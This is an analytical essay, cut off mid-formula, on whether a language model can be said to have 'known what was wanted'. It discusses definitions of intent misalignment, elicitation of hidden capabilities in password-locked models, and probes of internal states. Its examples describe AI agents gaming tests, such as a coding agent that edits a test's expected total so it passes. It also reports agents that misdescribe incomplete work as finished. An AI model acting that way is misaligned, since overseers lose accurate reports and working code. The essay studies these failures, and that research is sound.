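# Whether "the model knew what was wanted" is well-defined for language models

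## The knowledge test for misalignment

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want. When a system does something else, researchers usually suspect either a capability failure, in which the system could not do the task or could not tell what the task was, or misalignment, in which it understood the task and could do it but did something else. A common rule for telling them apart, the knowledge test, counts a failure as misalignment only if the system knew what was wanted and was able to do it. People apply much the same rule to each other. An employer, for example, treats a clerk who misread a form differently from one who read it correctly and still filed it in the wrong place. Whether the rule works for language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, depends on whether "the model knew what was wanted" has a definite meaning for them.

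Suppose a developer's program for adding up invoices fails a test, a short piece of code that checks the total for a sample invoice. She tells a coding agent, a language model that can open files, change them and run commands, to "make the tests pass". The agent changes the expected total in the test from 110 to 100, the incorrect figure that the program returns, and reports that all tests pass. The developer wanted the program to add correctly. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring without doing the intended task.

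Far simpler software has also passed tests without doing the intended task. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) mentions an older bug-fixing program that used genetic search, a kind of guided trial and error. Most of its proposed fixes passed weak tests by deleting the functionality that failed. There is little reason to ask whether that program knew what was wanted, but the question is harder to dismiss for a language model, because the same model can often explain why editing the test is cheating.

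### How language models learn to follow instructions

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (the weights) that training adjusts little by little. It takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers first train the network only to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives in the manner of the documents it learned from. It may follow a question with an answer, or with more questions, as on an exam sheet.

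Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. One method is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a much smaller set of examples, in this case instructions paired with good responses. Another is reinforcement learning, in which people or automatic checks score the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For a coding agent, the automatic check may well be a set of tests.

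The prompt is all the text the model takes as input when it produces the next token, including standing instructions, the user's request, any files the agent has opened, and the model's own earlier replies. A prompt can greatly change what a model does, but it doesn't change the weights.

### What hangs on the verdict

Sorting failures is useful in practice because the two faults call for different remedies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI. It classes harm as misalignment when the AI system "knowingly" causes it against the developer's intent, and as a mistake when the system did not know that the harm would follow. For example, an agent running a power grid makes a mistake if it overloads a transmission line, unaware that the line needs maintenance, and causes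 a power cut. A system is misaligned if it gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny while it "knows" them to be wrong.

The plan's main remedy for mistakes is to make AI systems more capable, helped by ordinary safety engineering: keeping the system out of extreme-stakes decisions, checking each action before it takes effect, and deploying in stages. The plan addresses misalignment with better human oversight of training and, if that fails, with monitoring and access controls that treat the model as an untrusted insider. Shah and colleagues judge severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than severe harm from misalignment, and they leave mistakes out of the scope of their plan. Classifying a failure as a mistake or as misalignment therefore determines both the remedy and whether safety researchers should work on the problem or leave it for a more capable model to fix.

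Greater capability can't be expected to fix misalignment. Chen and colleagues said they studied misalignment because they expected it to get worse as capabilities grow. They suggested that a capable model that had learned to win users' approval might write obfuscated code that looks good even on careful reading but does something harmful. In the invoice case, if the agent edited the test because it could not find the bug, a stronger agent will find the bug. But if it edited the test because passing tests by any means had scored well in training, a stronger agent may only get better at making the edit look innocent.

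With real agents, it is often hard to tell misalignment from an innocent mistake. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay of April 2026, describes work with two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Its author asked Opus 4.5 to convert a body of code to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. The agent added new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests still passed because nothing they checked had changed, and the agent described the result in its report as an "additive approach". When asked directly whether it had carried out the conversion, it said that it had not. The author's possible explanations include that training had punished the model for altering tests or making them fail, and that switching the tests to the new functions would have exposed faults. Across the failures in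 the essay, the author is often unsure whether the behaviour is misaligned or an innocent mistake that greater general ability would fix. The author's forecasts are also mixed, giving about a 70 per cent chance that these particular problems shrink greatly within a year, but the author strongly expects similar ones to persist wherever the work is very hard to check.

### Trying to do what someone wants

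The idea behind the sorting predates current models. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, proposed that an AI system A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition concerns motives and deliberately excludes knowledge and ability. In his example, an assistant goes out to buy apples because it believes H likes them, when H in fact prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned because it was trying to get H what H wants and was honestly mistaken about what that was. Better knowledge would make it more useful without making it more aligned. An aligned assistant would also consider whether to ask H first, weighing how much the choice matters against how annoying the question would be, and it could misjudge that too. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano called this property "intent alignment", a more specific name that is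 still used.

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) explains the purpose of the definition. People ultimately want behaviour alignment, which means a system that behaves as they want. The paper divides this into two problems, getting the system to intend the right thing and making it competent enough to carry out that intention. If developers solve the first problem, the remaining errors will come "by mistake, rather than out of malice", which should spare us the most damaging ones.

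Both works acknowledge that the definition leaves much unspecified. Kenton and colleagues note that no one knows how to express an AI system's intent mathematically, that it is unclear whether current systems have any, and that asking a system what it is trying to do would not settle the question because we would not know whether to trust the answer. Christiano calls his own definition "extremely imprecise". He argues that we cannot infer a system's motives from the objective it was trained on, since evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness but that does not make it what humans aim for. He finds "what H wants" even more problematic than "trying".

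Christiano's formula does not use the word "know". Knowledge becomes relevant when someone has to infer motives from behaviour. An assistant who buys apples when H wanted oranges may not have known H's taste, may have found no oranges in the shop, or may not care what H eats. If we can show that the assistant knew about the oranges and could have bought them, indifference looks like the remaining explanation. The knowledge test turns this argument by elimination into a rule, which can fail if the list of explanations is incomplete. Human shoppers are also sometimes distracted, for example, and a list that is adequate for them may still be too short for a neural network.

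Leike's *What is the alignment problem?* defines misalignment without referring to motives. A system has the capability if it could do the intended task, and it is aligned if it does the intended task as well as it could. Any failure is then a capability problem, an alignment problem or both. This is neater, and it makes clear that showing a system is misaligned requires showing that it could have done what it failed to do, which is generally very hard. Leike's analogy is a customer service representative who does not answer a question. The representative may not know the answer, or the employer may have forbidden giving it, and the caller cannot tell which without investigating the call centre.

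Leike's version and Christiano's can disagree about the apples. The assistant could have bought oranges but didn't, so on a literal reading of Leike the errand was an alignment failure. For it not to count as one, "could" has to include being able to find out what H wanted as well as being able to buy it. Much of the dispute over what a model "knew" is about what "could" means.

### The Codex definition

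The most exact statement of the test comes from Chen and colleagues. Their paper introduced Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, made by fine-tuning models of the GPT family on 159 gigabytes of Python from the code-sharing site GitHub. They doubted that anyone could say what such a model intends. If anything, they thought, Codex was better described as "trying" to continue the prompt than as "trying" to help the user. So they looked for conditions that an experiment could check. A model is intent misaligned, on their definition, if it outputs B in some case where the user would prefer A, and both of these hold:

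- the model is capable of outputting A;
- the model is capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

Here, a model is "capable" of a task if it has the capacity to do it, even if its usual behaviour does not show this. A model qualifies if someone can get it to do the task by rewording the prompt, fine-tuning it on much less data than the original training used, altering the network directly, or using some other technique that draws out an ability without adding one. Drawing out an ability is not easy to distinguish from adding one. A model also qualifies if it can do a larger task that requires the smaller one.

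These conditions don't mention "trying" or "knowing". They replace knowing what the user wants with a capacity to tell two kinds of situation apart, and a model can satisfy them whether or not it used that capacity when it failed. The conditions are also only sufficient, so a model that meets them is misaligned, but one that doesn't may or may not be. The other half of the test comes from the paper's informal gloss, in which a system that fails for lack of ability is "just incompetent". In a footnote to the definition, Chen and colleagues acknowledge "various problems and subtleties" without listing them. One that critics have since raised is that A and B could be either exact pieces of code or general properties, such as being free of bugs.

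DeepMind's 2025 plan uses a still broader sense of "know". Shah and colleagues call a system's behaviour misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, and which is therefore present in the system or in its training process. The factor counts even if the model cannot put it into words, provided that researchers could train a probe to detect it. A probe is a small classifier that reads information from a model's internal activity. If a model's joke about death upsets a user who is at a funeral, and nobody had told the model about the funeral, the reason for the harm is extrinsic and the joke is a mistake rather than misalignment.

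This reading makes misalignment easier to establish, but it uses "know" very broadly. Shah and colleagues count faulty training rewards among the intrinsic reasons, so an agent that edits tests because edited tests earned reward would "know" in their sense, even if the network never represented what the developer wanted. On the Codex definition, the same agent would count as incompetent unless it could tell the two kinds of request apart. Shah and colleagues' own example of a present-day mistake is also open to doubt. An AI system took a sarcastic suggestion seriously and advised people to add glue to pizza to make the cheese stick. If a probe could detect sarcasm in that system's internal activity, the case would seem to count as misalignment instead of a mistake.

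### The experiment of 2021

Chen and colleagues tested their definition on Codex models of several sizes. The largest solved 28.8 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, the paper's set of short programming tasks, at the first attempt, so these models were weak at programming by present standards. Each problem describes what a function should do and includes tests to check the result. For 30 of the problems, the team wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one count or a single mistyped character. The buggy code often ran without an error but gave a wrong answer.

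They then tested the models on 158 problems under different conditions. In one, three example problems with correct solutions came before the task. In another, the three solutions had subtle bugs. In a third, no examples came before the task. They drew the examples at random from the 30, excluding the task itself. Some prompts also included a comment line instructing the model to write correct code even if the code before it had bugs.

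The models wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. The instruction helped a little but did not close the gap. As models got larger, the code they wrote after buggy examples fell further short of what they could write, though it was not necessarily worse in absolute terms. Next-token training would produce this pattern, because sloppy code on GitHub tends to come with more sloppy code. Rohin Shah, later the first author of DeepMind's plan, suggested in the Alignment Newsletter in 2021 that larger models are presumably better at picking up this correlation. He concluded that such a model will "know" how to do what we want but will not be "motivated" to do it. A commenter replied that Codex works more like a simulator of whatever process writes code than like an agent with motives, so its function includes continuing buggy code with more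 bugs.

The conclusion that Codex was misaligned needs three premises. The first is that the models wrote buggy code when the user wanted correct code, which the experiment measured directly. The second is that the models were capable of writing better code, which Chen and colleagues inferred from the lower rate of bugs after correct examples. The third is that the models were capable of telling when the user wanted correct code. The team did not measure this, but inferred it from an assumption that the model could easily be fine-tuned to detect the instruction to write correct code.

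The assumption is plausible because a fixed line of text is very easy to detect, but for the same reason it is weak evidence that the model knew what was wanted. A model fine-tuned to flag a certain comment may have learned to do so during the fine-tuning, and it can detect the words without understanding that the person who wrote them wants the next function to work. The assumption also doesn't help with the prompts that had no instruction, where the model had to infer from the situation that the user wanted correct code. The experiment therefore didn't test the part of the definition that stands in for "the model knew what was wanted".

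Chen and colleagues worried most about the second premise. The buggy examples might have been so unlike the training data that the model was not capable of writing good code after them, even if it could after a clean prompt. That would be a failure of robustness, meaning that performance breaks down on unfamiliar input, rather than misalignment. They thought this was unlikely to be a large factor, because GitHub holds plenty of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of bugs. The reply is reasonable, but it relies on what the training data contain, and they ran no test to separate the two explanations.

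### Knower, knowing and thing known

Post-training has changed which of these premises is hard to accept. Codex had learned to continue code, but present-day agents have had long training in following instructions, and few people would doubt that they can detect one. In the example of the developer's agent, A is repairing the program and B is editing the test. Suppose the agent repairs the program when the developer adds "and leave the test files alone", and can say which of a range of such requests call for repairing the program and which for correcting an outdated test. The agent is then misaligned on the Codex definition, but there are still several grounds for doubting that "the model knew what was wanted".

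One doubt about the test is what "the model" refers to. It may mean the network, whose weights are the same in every conversation; the persona, the helpful assistant that post-training has taught the network to speak as; or this one conversation, with its prompt and the files opened so far. If the agent never opened a billing specification in another folder that says the total should be 110, the network lacked that fact in this conversation but would have had it in one where the agent opened the file. Redwood Research's essay raises the same question about agents that stop early, claim to have finished, and admit when asked that they had not. Something in the system seems to have registered that the work was incomplete, but the essay leaves open whether the persona had access to that understanding, and allows that the model as a whole may be more misaligned than the persona.

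While the agent types the new total, a probe might find a signal in the network that marks the edit as a cheat, and that signal might have no influence on what the agent types. The model would then have latent knowledge, which is information it holds but does not show in its ordinary behaviour. People who say of a colleague "she knew" usually mean accessible knowledge, which is information she could use at the time to decide what to do or to explain her decision. Latent knowledge satisfies DeepMind's definition, but inferring bad motives from knowledge requires more, because information that could not affect a decision is not evidence that the decision went against it.

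A model also can't know what was wanted if the instruction is underspecified and nothing around it settles the question. The developer who asked it to "make the tests pass" may have removed a ten per cent tax from the program last week and forgotten to update the test. In that case, 100 was the right total and editing the test was the right fix. If the files don't show whether she did this, even the most capable reader could only guess or ask, as Christiano's assistant might have asked about the oranges.

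## How much prompting or training still counts as revealing knowledge

The second condition of the Codex definition is that the model can tell requests for A from requests for B. A model may have this ability without showing it in its usual behaviour, so researchers have to bring it out through prompting, light further training or other methods, which are together called elicitation. Each method changes either the text the model receives or the network itself, and a large enough change can add knowledge that the model didn't have before. Someone who knows no Greek can sort Greek sentences by meaning after two years of lessons, but this doesn't show that she could read Greek all along.

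### Four ways to show a capability

A prompt can contain the answer, even though prompting looks like the safest of the four routes in the Codex definition because it leaves the weights alone. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that a model exhibits a capability if it gives good responses across representative inputs, and possesses it if it would do so under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself provide the capability. For example, a reasonable prompt can ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it can't include a French–English dictionary.

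In the invoice case, a researcher might ask the agent whether the developer wants the program repaired or the test corrected. Like the request for a professional translation, this question gives the agent no rule for deciding. If the researcher adds that a test is out of date whenever the developer deliberately changed the program's rules after writing the test, the prompt supplies knowledge, as a small dictionary would. A rough check is whether the added words would also help a competent person who didn't know how to tell the cases apart.

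A single prompt that works may be a fluke. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) therefore defines a capability as performance that stays well above a baseline across a range of prompts and despite small changes in wording. It calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the network's internal activity as it runs) brings it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it.

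That would rule out fine-tuning, the second route, as evidence of anything latent. This seems too strict, because in some experiments a single training example restores an ability that the researchers knew was there. The Codex condition is too loose. It allows fine-tuning on "much smaller" amounts of data than pre-training used, but a thousandth of ten trillion tokens is ten billion, which is plenty to teach a model something new.

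Researchers can reduce the risk of teaching a model new knowledge, rather than revealing what it already has, by training it without correct answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that methods which use no human labels can match or exceed human supervision on a variety of tasks, including training a general-purpose assistant. The models can't have learned these tasks from human labels in that training. This is good evidence that a model already had an ability such as solving maths problems, but weaker evidence that it knew what users wanted, since it could sort requests in several consistent ways and settle on one that no user had in mind.

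The third route, editing the network directly, has no natural upper limit, because anyone free to rewrite every weight could install a different model. Small edits are more informative. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, from 2025, trained only a few randomly chosen parameters of each network. Training 10 to 100 of them recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 per cent. A hundred 32-bit numbers hold at most 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph, so it is hard to believe that they contained the skill. But the recovery followed a smooth S-shaped curve as the number of parameters grew, with no jump that could serve as a boundary between revealing knowledge and teaching it.

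The last route is to infer the ability from a larger task that requires it. Suppose the invoice agent also reviews other programmers' work, rejecting changes that make a correct test agree with a faulty program and approving corrections to outdated tests. It could hardly do this without telling the two situations apart. But the inference depends on the larger task actually requiring the ability. If the sample contained no outdated tests, an agent could get a perfect score by rejecting every change to a test file, without any idea of what anyone wanted. The agent may also need prompting or fine-tuning before it reviews well, which again raises the question of how much help to allow.

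### Stating the budget

"The model could tell" is therefore incomplete until someone says how much help was allowed. Let c be an elicitation budget, in some unit such as training examples or bytes, and let α be a required accuracy. Relative to c and α, the model M "knew" what was wanted if some intervention I, with cost k(I) no greater than c, makes it separate the two kinds of situation with accuracy of at least α on fresh cases:

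max over all I with k(I) ≤ c of accuracy(I(M)) ≥ α

Raising the budget c can change a verdict from "did not know" to "knew", but never the reverse. "Did not know" is also hard to establish under the formula, because every intervention within the budget would have to fail, and researchers can try only some of them. Greenblatt and colleagues similarly note that a model that has failed on every prompt tried so far may succeed on one that nobody has found.

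The numbers in this table are invented. Researchers collect requests like the developer's. Half call for repairing the program and half for correcting an outdated test, so guessing scores 50 per cent. They fine-tune copies of the agent on increasing numbers of labelled requests and test each copy on new ones. They do the same with a control model, a network of the same design whose training text contained nothing about software tests.

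| Labelled examples (c) | Agent's accuracy | Control model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 50% |
| 4 | 83% | 52% |
| 32 | 93% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 81% |
| 20,000 | 97% | 94% |

If α is 90 per cent, the agent knew what was wanted on a budget of 32 examples but not on a budget of four. If α is 80 per cent, four examples are enough. The agent, its weights and its edit to the invoice test are the same in each case.

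A single cut-off for accuracy also hides uncertain cases. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), which is about reasoning problems, fixes a computing budget and uses two thresholds. Success is practically impossible below the lower threshold and reliable above the upper one. Between them, it varies a great deal from attempt to attempt. A test of what a model knew could use a similar middle category, which would probably include the agent after four examples.

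The number of examples is a poor measure for comparing a reworded prompt with an edited network. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) instead measures the length of the shortest program that gets a given level of performance out of a given model. The program can contain a prompt, training data or changes to the weights. For mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, programs of a few kilobytes could adapt pre-trained models to perform strongly. Checkpoints saved during training often needed megabytes to gigabytes to reach strong performance after pre-training alone, but less than a kilobyte after post-training. Under a one-kilobyte limit, an assistant can therefore count as knowing what was wanted when its base model does not, even if nearly all of the relevant information came from pre-training.

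Even a kilobyte is enough to cheat with. It holds 8,000 bits, and a choice between A and B takes only one, so it can list the answers to 8,000 such requests. The definition therefore requires fresh cases, which the researchers draw after they have fixed the intervention.

### Models with a known hidden ability

Greenblatt and colleagues tested elicitation on models whose abilities they knew in advance. They fine-tuned language models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. In the coding task, for example, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model learned to write code as badly as Pythia-1B unless the prompt contained the password. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. Their other tasks included competition mathematics, explaining faults in code, and MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions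 on academic subjects.

On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, which is multiple-choice, it took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written solution is more informative than a multiple-choice answer and harder to memorise. Labels for what a user wanted are more like the MMLU answers, so fine-tuning on only one or two examples could fail to reveal knowledge that the model has.

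The quality of the demonstrations also mattered. Those from Llama 7B, a weaker model, often left performance well below what the password gave, however many the team used. The team also tried reinforcement learning, in which the locked model got no demonstrations and only learned which of its own answers were correct. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding but much less in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B and therefore rarely produced a correct solution that training could reward. The same hidden ability can therefore seem present when tested with one method and absent when tested with another that takes similar effort.

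These models may be easier to unlock than models that hide an ability for some other reason. For most tasks, they learned to respond to the password by imitating a separate model that the team had trained specifically to do the task well, which may have made the ability easier to recover. In a toy experiment, small networks locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards, though the amounts were still small. The password hid skill at a task, which corresponds to the first Codex condition, being capable of A. The experiments didn't test whether a model can tell what a user wants.

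### Choosing the budget

One way to choose c is to compare the agent with a control model, as in the invented table. With 20,000 examples the control does nearly as well as the agent, so the agent's success is almost no evidence of what it knew beforehand. With 32 examples the agent scores 35 percentage points higher. But it is hard to find a control that lacks only the knowledge in question. A smaller or less trained network will usually learn more slowly too, so the agent might be ahead because it learns quickly from the 32 examples.

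A better comparison uses the same model with and without the relevant knowledge. In a companion experiment reported in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026), teaching a model a skill beforehand, such as multiplication written with operator signs, cut the information it later needed for the target task by a factor of about 10 to 100.

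They measure that information with a quantity called excess description length (EDL). Before each training example, researchers record how surprised the model is by the correct label, −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave to that label. They add up these figures over all n examples, and subtract n times the average surprise of the finished model on new examples:

EDL = Σᵢ [ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − L_test(θ*)]

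Here ℓ is the model's surprise at example i after training on the examples before it, and L_test(θ*) is the finished model's average surprise on new examples. Suppose a model's surprise at four labels is 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2 bits, and the finished model averages 0.2. The EDL is then (1 − 0.2) + (0.5 − 0.2) = 1.1 bits. Another model might need 1,000 examples, averaging 0.6 bits each, to reach the same final 0.2. Its EDL is 1,000 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 400 bits, which looks much more like teaching.

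Donoway and colleagues expect EDL per example to fall steadily as the data grow when training brings out an existing ability, and to rise at first when training teaches a new one. *Bits That Count* applies EDL to several families of models and finds that a few bits in a single example can often produce a large part of a model's maximum performance, while teaching a new ability takes orders of magnitude more information to reach comparable performance. This is the best evidence that revealing and teaching differ by more than a convention about c. Still, EDL depends on the training algorithm, and learning the answer format can distort the early part of the curve. Donoway and colleagues also state that EDL does not measure "knowledge" in any philosophical sense.

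Sample efficiency has a more basic problem as a test of knowledge, which is that the examples may supply the knowledge being tested. Donoway and colleagues say a single example is powerful because it shows the model which of several things it can already do is wanted. The right response to "What is 2 + 2?" might be "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example can settle which. If a model starts with m equally likely rules and an example is consistent with only one, the example removes log₂ m bits of uncertainty about the rule. This doesn't matter when testing whether the model can do A, but it does when testing whether the model already knew that the user wanted A. An agent that repairs the program after seeing one developer's preferred fix clearly had the skill, but it may have learned from the example what developers want.

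Testing for transfer partly solves this problem. Researchers could train the agent to report what people want using requests about translation or scheduling, then test it on requests about code. The examples would teach the agent which question to answer without showing it what people want from tests and programs. Greenblatt and colleagues found that hidden skills can transfer in this way. Fine-tuning on 512 demonstrations from one domain usually restored performance in other domains as well as fine-tuning on demonstrations from all of them did, even when each domain had its own password, though results on MMLU varied by subject. Demonstrations from a domain that the team had never locked did little to restore performance in the locked ones, so a failure to transfer is weak evidence that an ability is absent.

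Successful transfer is most convincing when the trained cases could not have taught the tested ones. Arbitrary facts meet this condition, since one stranger's birthday can't be worked out from another's. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) tested methods meant to delete information from models. For information learned in pre-training, its attack recovered at least 88 per cent of the model's original accuracy after every deletion method tested, provided the deletion had largely preserved the model's other abilities. But what a user wants is rarely as arbitrary as a birthday, so an agent might learn a general rule about helpfulness from the scheduling requests and apply it to code.

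### Stored belief or readiness to believe

Even if the agent passes on a tiny budget, transfer included, it might not have known what the developer wanted when it edited the test. *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994), by the philosopher Robert Audi, distinguishes the two states in its title. A person has a dispositional belief when she already believes something but isn't thinking about it, as most people believe they were born on a certain date even while cooking dinner. She has a mere disposition to believe something when she doesn't yet believe it but would if the matter came up. Someone quick at arithmetic who is asked whether 391 is divisible by 17 will soon believe that it is, but she probably had no belief about it beforehand.

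A correct answer under elicitation may come from a stored belief or from working the answer out. Limiting the information in the prompt doesn't help distinguish the two, because a person can work out the answer to the question about 391 by division even though the question doesn't contain it. Limiting the computation helps somewhat. An agent that needs two pages of written reasoning to conclude that the developer wants the program repaired resembles the person doing the division, while one that answers immediately is more likely to have stored the belief. But a network does a great deal of computation to produce even one token, and it may work out the answer in the process.

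Success after fine-tuning is even weaker evidence of what the agent believed, because the network that passes the test has different weights from the one that edited the invoice test. It shows that a small change to the original network was enough for it to tell the requests apart, which may mean only that the original was ready to acquire the belief.

Latent capacities of all these kinds satisfy the Codex definition, but they don't support the inference from knowledge to motive. If Christiano's shopper didn't think of the oranges, but would have if anyone had mentioned fruit preferences, buying apples doesn't show that she was indifferent to what H wanted. Likewise, an agent with only a disposition to believe might behave well if its software made it state what the developer wants before each change to a test. That step would do little for an agent that had already considered the developer's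 wishes and edited the test anyway.

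## Information present in the model but not used in the action

There are cases in between an agent that never considered what the developer wanted and one that considered it and edited the test anyway. The agent might, for example, have only latent knowledge of her wishes while it edits the test. Whether the agent "knew" then depends on which of four conditions the word requires:

- The information is readable if a probe can recover it from the network's activity.
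- It is influential if it changes at least some of the model's outputs.
- It is available if it can affect the action that the model is choosing now.
- It is reportable if the model can state it when someone asks.

Information can meet one of these conditions without meeting another. The signal is readable but not influential if the network produces it as a by-product of reading the files and no later computation uses it. It is influential but not available if it leads the agent to reject the same edit in another programmer's work but plays no part when the agent repairs code itself. Information is available but not reportable if, for example, an agent leaves tests alone more often in folders that deal with money but cannot say that money affected its choice. The agent might also correctly say, when the developer asks, that she wanted the program repaired, even though that information could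 not have affected the edit.

Readable information is enough for DeepMind's definition of misalignment, but inferring a bad motive requires available information. Information can be available without changing the action, as when a driver knows the speed limit and ignores it. Reportability matters most to someone who hopes to find out what the model knew by asking it, though whether to believe the answer is a separate problem.

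### What a probe shows

To train a probe for the developer's wishes, researchers could collect a few thousand requests and label each by whether the person wanted the program repaired or the test corrected. They would run the model on every request and record its activity at one token and one layer, a layer being one of the successive stages of the network's computation. Each recording is a vector h, a list of several thousand numbers. The researchers then fit a direction w and an offset b so that

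p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 when the person wanted a repair and close to 0 when she wanted the test corrected. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout. If the probe also sorts new requests correctly, the activity contains something that goes with the label.

But the researchers chose w, and the network may have no part that responds to activity in that direction. Similarly, a radiologist can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her hand, but the child doesn't use her bones to know her age. A sufficiently powerful probe could even infer what the developer wanted when the model itself had not. The activity at the first layer contains all of the developer's words, so a second language model could work out what she wanted from that activity. Researchers usually limit this risk by keeping the probe simple, as in the formula above.

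A probe may also detect something that merely accompanies the label. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, retested probes that other researchers had trained to tell whether a model took a sentence to be true. The original sentences contained no negations. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent once the set included sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". In the invoice case, tests that need correcting may tend to be old, so a probe could score well by detecting the date.

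Even if a probe correctly detects what the developer wanted, that information may appear too late in the network to affect the action. Information in these networks moves only from earlier tokens to later ones and from earlier layers to later ones. If the network first represents the developer's wish at layer 40 of 60, the earlier layers can't use it, at that token or any later one, unless the agent writes it down and reads it back as text. By layer 40, the network may already have mostly determined which file to edit.

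### Changing the signal

To find out whether information is influential, researchers alter the activity and see whether the output changes. Herrmann and Levinstein's simple case is grammatical number. After the word "People", a model should favour "are" over "is", and if researchers edit its representation of the word from plural to singular, it should favour "is". For the invoice agent, they could replace h with

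h′ = h − 2(w·h + b) w / |w|²

which reverses the probe's reading, so that a 0.9 probability that the developer wants a repair becomes 0.1. The prompt stays the same. They would also push the activity equally far in random directions, because a large enough disturbance of any kind can change what a network does.

If the agent now edits tests more often than after the random pushes, activity along w influences its choice. That activity still may not represent what the developer wants, because the same push could make the word "test" more likely. Consistent changes across several behaviors would be better evidence. If the activity does represent what the developer wants, reversing it should make the agent edit the test even where repairing the program is easier, describe the request differently, and stop objecting when other programmers make the same kind of edit.

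Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, trained a linear probe on a model's internal representation of the prompt to predict whether the response would comply with the instruction. The direction they found predicted compliance on tasks the probe had not seen, but not on unfamiliar types of instruction. Shifting the model's activations along this direction raised compliance more than random changes did, so the information could be read from the model and also influenced its responses.

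This is close to knowledge of what was wanted, but the probe was predicting success, and a model can contain signs that it will fail without representing what success would be. Heo and colleagues also found that the direction was more closely related to how the prompt was phrased than to how hard the task or instruction was. It may reflect whether a request is phrased in a way the model handles well. A low signal of this kind in the invoice agent would suggest that the agent was likely to go wrong, but not that it understood the request and disregarded it. A companion paper, *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (2025), found that internal states gave somewhat better estimates of whether a model had followed an instruction, but remained inadequate in more complex cases.

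### Recognising an answer the model never gives

Facts are easier to study than wishes, because researchers can look up the right answer. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) compared the facts that three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters could express with what a probe could read from the models. They used about 1,700 questions with a single correct answer, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from each model and added the correct answer if it was missing.

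They measured knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each made up of a correct and an incorrect answer, in which the correct one gets the higher score:

K = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs

The score can be external or internal. An external score uses only the probabilities the model gives to its output tokens. Gekhman and colleagues tried the probability that the model produces the answer, with and without an adjustment for length, and the probability that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. For the internal score, they used a linear probe trained on other facts. The probe gave a higher K than any external score for every model and every type of question. On average, its K was 40 per cent higher than that of the best external score, though the gap ranged from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma.

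One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and the correct answer, "Volvo Buses", a probability near zero. When the researchers asked it to check candidate answers, it gave both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" 0.98. The probe ranked every correct answer above every incorrect one. Information about the correct answer therefore had almost no effect when Gemma produced an answer and some effect when it checked one, and the probe could recover more of that information than Gemma used in either task.

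For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues call this perfect knowledge that the model fails to express. But the probe reads the model's activity when it is given the question together with a candidate answer. For these questions the researchers supplied the correct answer, and the experiment doesn't show that anything corresponding to it was active while the model was producing its wrong answers. Similarly, people often immediately recognise names they could not have recalled.

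The invoice agent may be in the same position. If it were given the sentence "the developer wants the program repaired, even if that takes longer", its network might produce activity that a probe classifies as agreement. But its prompt contained no such sentence when it edited the test, and its activity then may have contained nothing for the probe to detect. To show that the agent had the information during the edit, researchers would need to probe the activity that produced the edit, without telling the agent what the developer wanted.

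### What the model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) present a method that takes readings of this kind. Working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, they looked for the boundary between what a model can put into words and what it only processes. They borrowed the idea of a global workspace from neuroscience, where it means a small store of information that many parts of the brain can use at once and that a person can report.

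Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words the activity at a given layer makes the network ready to say, now or later. The team calculated how a small change in the activity h at layer ℓ and token t would change the final layer's activity at that token and later ones. They averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

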